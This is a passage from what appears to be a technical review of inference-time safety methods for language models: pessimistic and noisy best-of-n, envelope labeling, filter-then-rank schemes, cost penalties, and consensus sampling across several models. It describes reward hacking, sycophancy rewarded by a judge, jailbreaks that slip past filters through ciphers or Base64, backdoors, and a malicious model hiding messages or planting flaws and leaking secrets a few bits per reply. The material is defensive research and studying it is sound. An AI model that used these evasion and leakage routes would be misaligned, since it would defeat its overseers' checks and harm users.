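More noise protects privacy and reduces reward hacking, but it wastes information in the scores. Jain and colleagues calculate that a noise scale of ε/√C balances reward hacking against wasted information. Privacy requires no more noise than this if the privacy budget P is at least 2Δ√C/ε, which is about 0.8 when Δ = 0.1, C = 2 and ε = 0.35. A less accurate reward model lowers this threshold, because selection should rely on it less and so already needs more noise.

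At that noise scale, the regret is on the order of ε√C. Huang and colleagues had shown that the exponential weighting used in soft best-of-n can miss this target at every setting, but the result from Jain and colleagues differs because they assume normally distributed reward errors. Their result also requires a number of draws that grows exponentially as the noise shrinks, and nobody can check whether a given number of draws increases regret without knowing C.

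The other method adds noise to both the threshold and the scores in the pessimistic rule. It doesn't assume that errors are normally distributed, and its regret is on the order of √(C(ε² + Rσ)), where σ is the total noise. The privacy loss depends on how many outputs the rule examines before accepting one, so accepting one early leaves more of the privacy budget for later questions. In one test with 16 candidate outputs per question, measuring privacy loss this way let the system answer about three times as many questions.

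Jain and colleagues also repeated Huang and colleagues' comparison using Phi-3-Mini at n = 4,096. On grade-school maths with OASST, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.2%, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9% and its private version by 0.8%. These results closely match the original ones.

On the college questions, however, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n with the Llama reward model raised accuracy by 25%, while Jain and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 13%. The models and subjects were nominally the same and n differed only by a factor of two, so the results must be sensitive to details of the setup.

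### Choosing which outputs to label

A developer who can afford some expert labels can use them to correct the reward model instead of working around its errors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* addresses which outputs the experts should label before the developer trains a model on the corrected scores. Labeling ordinary outputs from the base model is inefficient when the worst errors are rare.

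The method, envelope sampling, covers every reward function within a set distance of the current one. For each output, it finds the highest probability the output could have after a model is trained on any one of those functions. These probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, form the envelope, and the experts label outputs drawn from it. In practice, a developer can sample from a model already trained on the current scores and accept its less likely outputs more often.

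The paper proves that the regret after training is at most half the product of the training strength, the variance of the remaining error on the labeled distribution, and a coverage factor. The coverage factor is the most that training could raise any output's probability above its probability in the labeled distribution. The envelope minimizes the worst case of this factor. The proof assumes that both the true reward and the corrected reward are close to the current one, which a developer typically can't verify.

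Suppose 3% of base outputs are bad, spread evenly over K kinds, and the reward model overrates all of them. Strong training against the reward model would make almost every output bad. If each label corrects only the output it applies to, the envelope finds all K kinds with on the order of K log K labels, and no other way of choosing outputs can do much better. Sampling from the base model takes about 33 times as many labels.

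In one experiment, a Qwen model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and an automated judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimization raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% with 256 labels on ordinary outputs, but fell to 2.1% with 256 envelope labels.

In another experiment, researchers trained a small model to write clinical notes, using a judge that favored complete documentation. They revised the judge's instructions after examining only eight labeled notes. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After training, this share was 19.8% if the eight notes came from the base model and 1.0% if they came from the envelope. Eight notes from the base model would include one with that many invented vital signs only about 12% of the time. The labels came from a larger language model, not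 from physicians, so any mistakes it shares with the judge would remain.

### What a small average loss allows

These methods were designed to protect average quality, but each also implies a limit on how much more likely a harmful output can become.

| Method | Proven result | Largest rise in an output's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic rule | Regret on the order of ε√C | About (R/β + 1)-fold |
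| Penalty on unfamiliar outputs | Better than best-of-n in a linear, normally distributed model | n-fold |
| Noisy best-of-n | Privacy, and regret on the order of ε√C if errors are normal | n-fold |
| Envelope labels, then training | Limit on regret if training reaches its exact optimum | e^(R/β)-fold |

The limit for the pessimistic rule can be loose. In the running example, the ideal β allows an output to become about 450 times as likely as under the base model. Suppose the reward model gives a perfect score of 1 to a kind of output with a true reward of 0 and a base probability of 0.0001. That mistake alone accounts for ε = 0.01. The rule could return such outputs 4.5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.045, and still satisfy its guarantee, even if the outputs are dangerous.

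The guarantee covers a severe harm only if the true reward for that harm is very negative. Suppose that ordinary outputs have true rewards between 0 and 1, while a harmful output with a base probability of one in a million has a true reward of about −1,000, but the reward model scores it like an ordinary output. This error adds about 1,000² × 0.000001 = 1 to the mean squared error, so ε rises from 0.01 to about 1.

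A developer who knew this would raise β to about 0.22. No output could then become more than about 5.5 times as likely, and the harm rate would stay below six in a million. The rule would be safe because it would do little to favor outputs with higher reward. Its formal guarantee would also be useless for ordinary quality, because it would allow an average loss of several points, when ordinary outputs differ by at most one point.

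A developer who estimated ε from 10,000 labeled outputs would probably see no harmful ones and would keep β at 0.0022. The harm rate could then rise to 0.045%, for an average loss of 0.45, ten times what the developer expected. The theorem would still be correct, but the developer would have applied it with the wrong ε.

Best-of-10 limits the probability of the same harm to one in 100,000, and this bound requires no estimate of the reward model's error. A guarantee on average loss covers rare catastrophes only if someone has assigned them a loss and measured how often the reward model misses them. A separate filter can remove the need to assign a loss to harm by rejecting harmful outputs first, so that the pessimistic rule applies only to those that pass.

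## Filtering for safety and then ranking by reward

A developer who filters candidates before ranking them does not need the reward model to recognize harm. The safety of the result then depends on how many harmful outputs pass the filter and how highly the reward model ranks them.

### What a filter leaves behind

Let f be the share of harmful outputs that the filter accepts on a given prompt, and s the share of harmless outputs that it accepts. A single draw is harmful and passes with probability pf. It is harmless and passes with probability (1 − p)s. The harm rate among accepted outputs, h, is therefore

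h = pf / (pf + (1 − p)s)

Suppose 1% of draws are harmful, and the filter accepts 5% of harmful outputs and 95% of harmless ones. Accepted harmful outputs make up 0.05% of all draws and accepted harmless ones make up 94.05%, so h, the harmful share of accepted outputs, is about 0.05%. If the system returns the first accepted output, the harm rate stays at h no matter how many draws it takes.

The filter multiplies the odds of harm by f/s, here 1/19, whatever the base harm rate is. If an attacker finds a prompt on which half of all draws are harmful, the harm rate after filtering is 5%. At a base rate of 90%, it is 32%.

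Real filters vary widely. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) tested its own classifier and seven other open models, each allowed to flag at most 5% of safe items. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 filters on answers from small reasoning models, half of which had their refusals suppressed. The table applies the formula to the best two filters from the first comparison and the most balanced one from the second. Because the two benchmarks differ, the rows show a range of results but don't rank the filters.

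| Filter | Harmful outputs accepted | Harmless outputs accepted | Harm rate left if p = 1% | Harm rate left if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 6.8% | 95% | 0.07% | 6.7% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 34.3% | 95% | 0.36% | 26.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.6% | 85.2% | 0.13% | 11.1% |

These acceptance rates are averages over many prompts, but the formula needs the rates for one prompt. A filter that catches 93% of harmful outputs overall might catch almost none on a topic it handles badly. Wu and colleagues found such a weakness when attackers encoded their requests with a cipher or in Base64. Under this attack, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 score on final answers, which combines missed harm and false alarms, was 35%, compared with 86% overall. For harms that no inspection can detect, f equals s and the filter changes nothing.

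A developer can make a filter stricter, but meeting a given risk target requires rejecting at least a minimum share of outputs. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives this minimum as (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the average risk before filtering, α is the target and no output's risk exceeds 1. A filter can achieve this minimum only if it rejects only the riskiest outputs. To bring a 1% harm rate down to 0.05%, a filter must reject at least 0.95% of draws. The filter in the worked example rejects 5.9%, and most of those draws are harmless.

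### How ranking finds the filter's mistakes

Returning the first accepted output ignores quality, so a developer may prefer to draw n outputs and return the accepted one with the highest proxy reward. Wachi and colleagues use the term contamination for harmful outputs that pass the filter, amplification for when ranking makes those outputs more likely to be returned, and "safety hacking" for when one of them becomes the final answer.

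In the worst case, the reward model ranks every accepted harmful output above every accepted harmless one. The procedure then returns a harmful output whenever the filter accepts at least one harmful draw out of n, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − pf)ⁿ. The table uses the filter from the worked example.

| n | First accepted output | Filter, then rank (worst case) | Rank without a filter (worst case) |
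|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 39% | above 99.9% |

In this worst case, the filter has the same effect as a 20-fold reduction in the base harm rate, so a developer can take roughly 20 times as many draws for the same limit. A large n soon offsets this gain. With 100 draws and p = 1%, the filter would have to catch 99.9% of harmful outputs to keep the limit at one in a thousand. With Iris Content Guard's average rates, the developer could take only one draw.

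A real reward model ranks some accepted harmful outputs high and others low. Wachi and colleagues' bounds for a finite n take this into account. For any score t, let A be the probability that a single draw is harmless, passes the filter and scores above t. Let B be the same probability for a harmful draw. The procedure returns a harmful output with probability at least

(1 − A)ⁿ − (1 − A − B)ⁿ

This is the probability that no accepted harmless draw scores above t while at least one accepted harmful draw does. In that event a harmful output must win. The probability of returning a harmful output is also at most

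1 − (1 − B)ⁿ + (1 − A − B)ⁿ

because a harmless output must win if some accepted harmless draw scores above t and no accepted harmful one does. Both bounds hold for every t, so a developer can choose whichever t makes each one tightest.

If t is the highest score that any accepted harmless output can reach, then A is zero. If accepted harmful outputs that score above t together have a base probability of 0.01, the procedure returns a harmful output with probability at least 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This lower bound is 0.63 at n = 100 and 0.99 at n = 500.

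The upper bound can be low when harmful outputs that pass the filter rarely score highly. Suppose that 5% of draws are harmless, pass the filter and score above some t, but only one draw in 100,000 is harmful, passes the filter and scores above t. With 100 draws, the chance of returning a harmful output is at most 0.7%. Even if 2% of accepted outputs are harmful, ranking therefore makes a harmful result less likely than choosing an accepted output at random would.

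As n grows, whether the chosen output is harmful depends on whether harmful or harmless outputs are more common among the accepted outputs with the very highest scores. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing a harmful output approaches 1 if there are score thresholds, rising with n, above which the expected number of accepted harmless outputs shrinks to zero while the expected number of accepted harmful ones grows without limit. This happens, for example, when true reward is bounded and reward errors are normally distributed with a larger spread for accepted harmful outputs than for accepted harmless ones. Gui, Shao and colleagues found the same effect in best-of-n without a filter.

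In one simulation, 39% of draws were harmless and passed the filter, 1% were harmful and passed, and the filter rejected the other 60%. The harmless outputs that passed had a true reward of 0.8, and the reward model's errors on them had a standard deviation of 0.2. The harmful outputs that passed had a true reward of 0.2 and an error standard deviation of 1.0. As n increased from 1 to 8,192, the harmful share of returned outputs rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

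When Wachi and colleagues gave both groups the same error spread of 0.2, the harm rate instead fell to zero by n = 32. So drawing more samples had raised the harm rate only because the harmful group had larger errors.

### Why small average errors don't prevent it

A filter and a reward model can both be nearly perfect on average and still fail on the same output. Wachi and colleagues' two-output example, in which the harmful output has base probability ε, also includes a filter. Suppose the filter scores that output at exactly the acceptance threshold b instead of 0, and the reward model overestimates its reward by ξ. Their root-mean-square errors are then b√ε and ξ√ε, both small when ε is small.

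With b = 0.8, ξ = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, these errors are 0.008 and 0.001. But about 46,000 draws make a harmful answer 99% likely, because the harmful output only has to appear in one of them.

A small filter error limits the harm rate among accepted outputs. Every harmful output the filter accepts has a squared error of at least b², so the harm rate is at most e²/(b²a), where e is the filter's root-mean-square error and a is its acceptance rate. With e = 0.05, b = 0.8 and a = 0.94, the bound is 0.42%. It applies before ranking, which can raise the rate.

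A higher threshold tightens this bound but weakens Wachi and colleagues' bound on the true reward lost when the filter rejects good outputs. That loss can grow in proportion to e/(1 − b). With e = 0.05 and b = 0.95, the bound is at least as large as the range of true reward, so it guarantees nothing about quality.

### Staying close to the filtered distribution

Since ranking causes the amplification, a developer can limit it by limiting how far selection moves from the distribution of accepted outputs. For a chi-squared divergence of χ² from that distribution, Wachi and colleagues' bound from earlier limits the final harm rate to

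h + √(χ²h(1 − h))

The number of draws doesn't appear in this bound. With h = 0.053%, as in the worked example, a divergence of 1 allows a harm rate of up to 2.4%. A divergence of zero means choosing at random among accepted outputs, and the harm rate is then h.

Their constrained pessimistic sampler, cPes, applies the pessimistic weighting of Huang and colleagues only to accepted candidates. It clips the proxy rewards to a fixed range of width R so that one extreme score can't dominate. It then samples a candidate according to the weights, or abstains if the filter accepted none.

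The divergence of cPes is at most R/β, where β sets how cautious the sampler is. With R = 4 and β = 1, this bound limits the harm rate in the worked example to 4.7%. The unfiltered rule's cap of R/β + 1 on each weight also applies here, so no accepted output can become more than five times as likely. This gives a tighter limit of 0.27% on the harm rate.

In the simulation, cPes with β = 1 kept the harm rate between 1.5% and 2.4% at every n. With β = 0.02, it relied much more on the scores, and the rate reached 15.2% at n = 8,192.

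The sampler limits how much ranking by reward can increase the rate of harmful outputs, but it doesn't remove harmful outputs that passed the filter. It receives no information about which accepted outputs are harmful, so it can still favor harmful ones with high proxy rewards. If 10% of accepted outputs are harmful on some prompt, even picking an accepted output at random will return a harmful one 10% of the time.

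### Tests with language models

Wachi and colleagues tested the same procedures on 714 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and used another 179 for calibration. They drew 256 answers to each request from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and the Beaver reward model ranked those that passed. A separate classifier from HarmBench determined which answers counted as harmful. The rates below exclude abstentions.

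To find out where the harm came from, the researchers separated cases where the filter had accepted only harmful candidates from cases where it had accepted both harmful and harmless ones and a harmful one had the highest proxy reward. They also repeated the test with another reward model, Skywork, and with another filter, ShieldGemma.

| Filter and reward model | Harm rate, n = 1 | Harm rate, n = 256 | Only harmful candidates accepted, n = 256 | Harmful candidate outscored harmless ones, n = 256 |
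|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

More draws made it much less likely that the filter would accept only harmful candidates. With Beaver, however, harmful candidates ranked first often enough that the harm rate still rose. They ranked first less often with Skywork, and the harm rate fell. The answers, filter decisions and harm labels were identical in the first two rows, so the ranking must explain the difference.

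With the Beaver reward model, increasing n raised proxy reward but worsened ratings by GPT-5 mini, which penalized both unsafe and useless answers. The cPes sampler made both changes smaller. But with Skywork, it returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time at n = 256, versus 6.8% for plain ranking, because it made less use of a ranking that happened to favor safe answers. Its guarantee protects developers who don't know whether the reward model ranks harmful answers high or low. Those with good evidence that it ranks them low may do better without cPes.

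In these tests, ranking with Beaver added only 4.3 percentage points to a harm rate that was already 9.1% with a single draw. Contamination was a larger problem than amplification, as the formula for h predicts when every prompt is a harmful request. The choice of filter probably also contributed, since Wu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 misses harmful text considerably more often than it blocks harmless text. The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes too, so the exact rates are less reliable than the comparison between reward models. Also, 256 draws are too few to test the prediction that harm eventually becomes almost certain.

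### Calibrating a penalty for harm

Instead of a hard filter, a developer can subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, rank outputs by

r − λc

where r is the proxy reward, c is the score of a learned cost model, and λ is the price of one unit of cost. With λ = 0.6, an output that costs 10 points more than another still wins if its proxy reward is more than 6 points higher.

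Practitioners usually set λ by trial and error, but Chittepu and colleagues derive it from a budget for average cost. They look for the policy that maximizes average reward minus a KL penalty while keeping average cost within the budget. For a given λ, the solution is the exponentially weighted policy that KL-regularized training aims for when the reward is r − λc. Its average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the budget. They ran this search on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, then used r − λc with the resulting λ as the score for best-of-20.

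| Budget for average cost | λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | None found | – |

In these experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, best-of-20 met every feasible budget, but the sacrifice required rose steeply near the limit of what the base model could produce. The theory applies exactly only to the exponentially weighted policy, which best-of-n approximates, so the measurements are better evidence that the method meets its budget.

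A further theorem covers the error from estimating λ on a finite sample, but its constants are large. It applies only with more than six billion responses per prompt when rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, λ ≤ 2, and β = 1.

The guarantee assumes that the cost model is fixed and bounded, that some policy stays strictly below the budget, and that later prompts resemble the calibration prompts. It limits the average learned cost over all prompts. A harmful output with a low learned cost uses almost none of the budget, just as a falsely accepted output passes a filter. Even with a perfect cost model, many harmless outputs could offset a rare catastrophe in the average. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that limits on expected cost can miss rare, severe failures.

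Another difficulty is that the cost model learned from comparisons, so its raw scores, like those of a reward model, have no fixed meaning. Chittepu and colleagues used a budget of −4 for the Llama model but 0.8 for a Qwen model.

Tests on 1,024 prompts gave mixed results. According to separate learned reward and cost models, the calibrated penalty made best-of-20 much less harmful and gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the same outputs, helpfulness and harmlessness were similar with no penalty, the calibrated penalty and a larger penalty.

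Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate the two qualities well, because its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. That may be right, but the penalty may also have improved scores from learned cost models more than it improved actual safety.

### A cost limit for every output

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) limit the safety cost of each output, instead of the average cost, in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. "Almost surely" means "with probability one". In their method, InferenceGuard, each new token can add to a running safety cost, and the system tracks how much of a fixed budget remains. If the budget runs out, the text receives an infinite penalty.

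The proof relies on that infinite penalty. If a policy had any chance of exceeding the budget, its expected penalty would be infinite, so an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty must stay within the budget with probability one. Costs must be nonnegative, because negative costs on later tokens could bring text that had exceeded the budget back within it. The proof also assumes that some policy has a finite expected penalty.

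This guarantee doesn't allow good outputs to offset bad ones, so it is stronger than a limit on average cost. But it counts an output as safe if its learned cost stays within the budget. If the cost model assigns a low cost to dangerous instructions, the system can return them every time without violating the guarantee.

The working version also differs from the one in the theorem. It samples several short continuations at a time, uses a small trained network to predict which ones will stay within budget, and continues from the best. It replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one, and its limited search may miss the optimal policy. With Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, 91.04% of responses stayed within budget.

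All responses from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, met the safety constraint. The test set has 3,400 examples, so even with no observed violations, the 95% upper limit on the average violation rate is about 0.09%. The cost model that guided the search also judged the results, so these results don't show how often it missed real harm. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks for later work.

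### Ranking by a safety signal

A developer can also rank by safety alone. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, do this without a reward model, a filter or a cost model. They studied small models that had learned to reason about safety rules from examples written by stronger models. These models often gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same request, and their activations were closer to those of the model before safety training on unsafe answers than on safe ones.

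Their method draws eight answers, runs each through both the trained and the original model, and returns the one whose last-token activations differ most between the two models. The table gives average changes relative to a single draw, across 42 teacher-student combinations. Negative numbers in the first three columns mean fewer successful attacks.

| Ranking signal | DAN attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | StrongREJECT attacks | Grade-school maths score | General knowledge score |
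|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% | −7.6% | −11.4% |
| KL divergence between the models | −19.1% | −17.0% | −31.9% | −29.8% | −36.4% |
| Self-certainty | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% | +6.0% | −5.8% |

Self-certainty measures how confident the model is in its own answer. It can help on maths problems, but here it made harmful answers much more common.

The method doesn't use a cost model and has no formal guarantee. Only the general limits for best-of-8 apply, so a bad ranking signal could raise a low harm rate almost eightfold. The possible gain was also much larger than the measured one. On a prompt where half of the answers are harmful, a perfect ranking would return a harmful one only once in 256 tries.

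The signal seems specific to this kind of safety training. In models with ordinary instruction tuning, the same ranking changed attack success by less than 3%. The ranking also did little against PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. With the ranking, PAIR succeeded on 66% of requests to a small Llama model, compared with 68% without it. On a Qwen model, PAIR succeeded on 18% of requests either way.

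## Drawing on several models when no single one is trusted

Filters, cost models and counts of harmless draws all depend on harm being recognizable in a finished output. The limits on selection also assume a single base distribution with a low harm rate, and a developer can't confirm that the rate is low for a harm nobody can recognize.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give two examples of such harms. A model might hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture (steganography) or plant a security flaw in a long program. They cite proofs that some hidden messages are undetectable from the output alone, and that detecting malicious code is intractable in general. Many real cases are easier than these proofs suggest. For example, rewording a text often destroys a hidden message, although some schemes survive it.

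Kalai and colleagues propose comparing the probabilities that several models give an output instead of inspecting its content. A model that hides a message in a picture gives that exact picture a much higher probability than an ordinary model would. A model that generates its output token by token can compute this probability. If two models independently produced the same output, returning it would be reasonable even if one of them were malicious, because the other model produced it too. Long outputs almost never match exactly, so the method compares the probabilities that the models give the same output.

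### Consensus sampling step by step

The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The developer also chooses R, the maximum number of rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
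4. If the output is rejected, start a new round. After R rejections, abstain.

The table shows step 3 for three invented programs, with k = 3 and s = 2. Model C is malicious.

| Program | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | 60% |
| Contains a planted flaw | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.0006% |
| Brilliant, but only A would write it | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

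As the third row shows, the method rejects anything that only one model would write, even if it is good, because an exceptionally good model and a malicious one can look the same from outside.

### Proof of the harm limit

Let m(y) be the average probability that all k models give output y, and let l(y) be the average of the s lowest. A round draws y with probability m(y) and accepts it with probability l(y)/m(y), so it returns y with probability

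m(y) × l(y)/m(y) = l(y)

Now take any s of the models. Their average probability for y is at least l(y), since l(y) averages the s lowest values. Adding up over all harmful outputs shows that one round returns a harmful output with a probability no higher than the average harm rate of those s models. This is true of the s safest models in particular, and R rounds can raise the probability at most R-fold. Therefore

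harm rate ≤ R × average harm rate of the s safest models

The proof doesn't use a definition of harm, so the limit covers every kind of harm at once, including harm that can't be detected. The limit applies to each prompt separately.

Suppose two of three models are safe, each with a harm rate of 0.0001, and the method runs for up to R = 10 rounds. The method's harm rate is then at most 0.001, even if the third model's outputs are always harmful. In that case, returning an output from a randomly chosen model would cause harm a third of the time. If each round succeeds with probability 0.3, all ten fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, so the method abstains about 3% of the time.

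Kalai and colleagues also prove that the unsafe models have very little control over the result. The method is equivalent to drawing R outputs from the safe models and letting the unsafe models influence only which output is returned, if any. A malicious model therefore has no more power than the worst possible reward model in best-of-R. With R = 10, there are 11 possible choices, counting abstention, so one reply can leak at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits of a secret.

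With s = 2, the limit would be useless if only one of the three models were safe, because the two safest would include a harmful one. Setting s = 1 would restore the limit, but any single model could then make the system abstain every time by assigning zero probability to everything the others generate.

### How overlap determines abstention

The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. If two of three models are safe, each round succeeds with probability at least half the overlap of the safe pair, whatever the third model does. The table uses this minimum and the harm rate of 0.0001 from the example.

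| Overlap of the safe models | Abstention at R = 10 | Rounds needed for 3% abstention | Harm limit with that many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6 | 0.06% |
| 0.6 | 2.8% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 34 | 0.34% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 700 | 7% |

A developer can reduce abstention by allowing more rounds, but the harm limit rises in proportion to the number of rounds. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule achieves a better trade-off for a given set of models, if safety is judged by the worst case for which s models are safe.

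### Origins in copyright protection

The method grew out of *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which studies how to stop a model from reproducing works in its training data. The paper compares the model with a "safe" model that had no access to the work in question. If the model is at most 2ᵇ times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output, it is also at most 2ᵇ times as likely to produce a copy of the work, which the safe model could do only by coincidence.

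To build such a model, they split the training data so that each work is in only one half, and train one model on each half. For every work, one of the two models is then safe because it never trained on that work. The combined model gives each output the lower of its two probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose each model outputs a different memorized work half the time, and the two models otherwise sample from the same distribution. Each memorized work has zero probability under the other model, so the combined model never outputs it. Every other output becomes twice as likely as it was under either model.

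The rescaling is a weakness because it divides by the overlap, which can be tiny. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) proves that a prompt describing only a work's ideas can make such a combined model recite the work. Suppose one model always answers the prompt with the exact text, while the other has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing it. The text is then the only output both models can produce, so rescaling raises its probability to 100%. Consensus sampling with s = 1 also uses the lower of the two models' probabilities, but doesn't rescale it. With R = 10, it would return the text with probability at most one in 100 million and otherwise abstain.

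Vyas and colleagues also tested a form of rejection sampling on a model that generates small images. They added many copies of two pictures to the training data, and the model reproduced both. They then rejected any image that the full model made more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely as either model trained on half the data did. This removed 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 images sampled afterwards was a copy.

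A factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ can be a meaningful limit on copying, because a safe model would produce a given picture with an estimated probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. The same factor would give no protection against a planted flaw with a base probability of one in a billion, or about 2⁻³⁰. Safety therefore requires a much smaller factor than copyright protection does, and the models must overlap much more to keep abstention low.

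### Experiments with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues first tested consensus sampling on strings of 64 random bits. One safe source used fair coin flips, and the other produced ones 52% of the time. A third source fixed between 1 and 16 secret positions to spell a message. The method suppressed long messages much more than short ones, as the theory predicts. A fair source spells a given one-bit message by chance in half of its strings, so agreement between sources is no evidence against a hidden message of that length, but it spells a given 16-bit message in only one of every 65,536 strings on average.

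The second experiment used the image model Janus-Pro-7B and 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". One of three sources hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in its pictures, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150. Each row below covers 30 runs.

| Method | Abstained | Returned a picture with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of source | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
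| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

This was an easy case, and Kalai and colleagues call it a sanity check. Both safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The malicious source was easy to identify because it assigned probability one to its own picture and zero to every other. Half of all rounds should therefore succeed, which predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% for R = 1 to 4. The results are close to these rates, given the small sample. With no failures in 30 runs, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is still 12%.

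### Why long outputs rarely overlap

Separately trained models can have similar habits and still hardly overlap on long texts. Suppose a text has places where two wordings are equally good, and at each one, one model picks the first wording 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. With one such place, the overlap is 80%. With 100 independent places it is about 4%, and with 1,000 it is below one in a billion. Real models may overlap somewhat more, because a model that starts with one convention tends to keep to it.

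Vyas and colleagues measured the limit on the density ratio token by token for two 350-million-parameter language models, trained in the same way on different data. It grew by an average of 0.23 bits per token. If that rate held for 1,000 tokens, the ratio could reach 2²²⁸.

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on two language models fine-tuned from the same base. Both had learned to end every reply with a joke, but each began with a different word. Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, even with up to 64 rounds for each. Because the first words differed, it rejected every complete reply, even though the rest of the reply might have been acceptable to both models.

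Their alternative takes the lower of the two probabilities for each next token and rescales before continuing. This kept the joke in 305 of 320 replies and removed both opening words from all of them. But the rescaling factors multiply from token to token, as density ratios do in any step-by-step selection, so the R-fold limit on harm no longer applies. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) addresses a related problem by keeping the whole text so far about equally likely under both models. Its method reproduced substantially less memorized text than that of Vyas and colleagues.

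Overlap is easier to achieve when answers are short, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest having several large models write short hints for a small trusted model, which then writes the output. They haven't tested this, and it would work only if the small model's outputs depended little on which hint it received.

### Shared failures and repeated queries

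Models that resemble each other overlap more, but they are also more likely to share faults. If the supposedly safe models share a fault, the limit on harm still holds, but it is R times a risk that is already high. To get past consensus sampling with a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behavior), an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s models. Some jailbreaks, however, work on many models at once. In a talk on the method, Adam Kalai (2025) gave the example of models with a 5% chance of being jailbroken, for which a tenfold limit is not very useful. The method is better suited to harms that a safe model would almost never cause.

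Models from different companies don't necessarily fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. These studies measured wrong answers, not planted harms, but they weaken the case for assuming independence.

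In the experiments by Narang and colleagues, four models learned the same language task, and some of them also learned to give bad medical advice. When a token needed support from three of the four models, bad advice appeared in 1 of 80 replies if one model had learned to give it, 13 if two had, and 36 if three had.

Risk also builds up over repeated queries. In the three-model example, the limit of 0.001 per reply adds up to 1 over 1,000 replies, so it no longer guarantees anything. At 3.5 bits per reply, a malicious model could in principle leak a 20-digit card number in about 20 replies. Cohen proves a similar result for copyright, showing that a model can satisfy the density-ratio limit on every prompt, with an arbitrarily small b, and still let a user reconstruct its entire training set by asking enough questions.

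### Replacing abstention with a forced answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it takes the s rejected outputs that had the highest chances of acceptance, or all R if R is less than s. For each of these, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities the models assign to it, then returns the output with the highest total.

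The harm limit then has an extra term:

R × average harm rate of the s safest models + (chance that all rounds fail) × (chance that the forced answer is harmful)

Cui and colleagues assume a safe majority and treat the extra term as negligible, because the chance that all rounds fail shrinks exponentially as R grows. The term may not be negligible at a practical R. In the three-model example, it could add as much as 2.8 percentage points to a limit of 0.1%.

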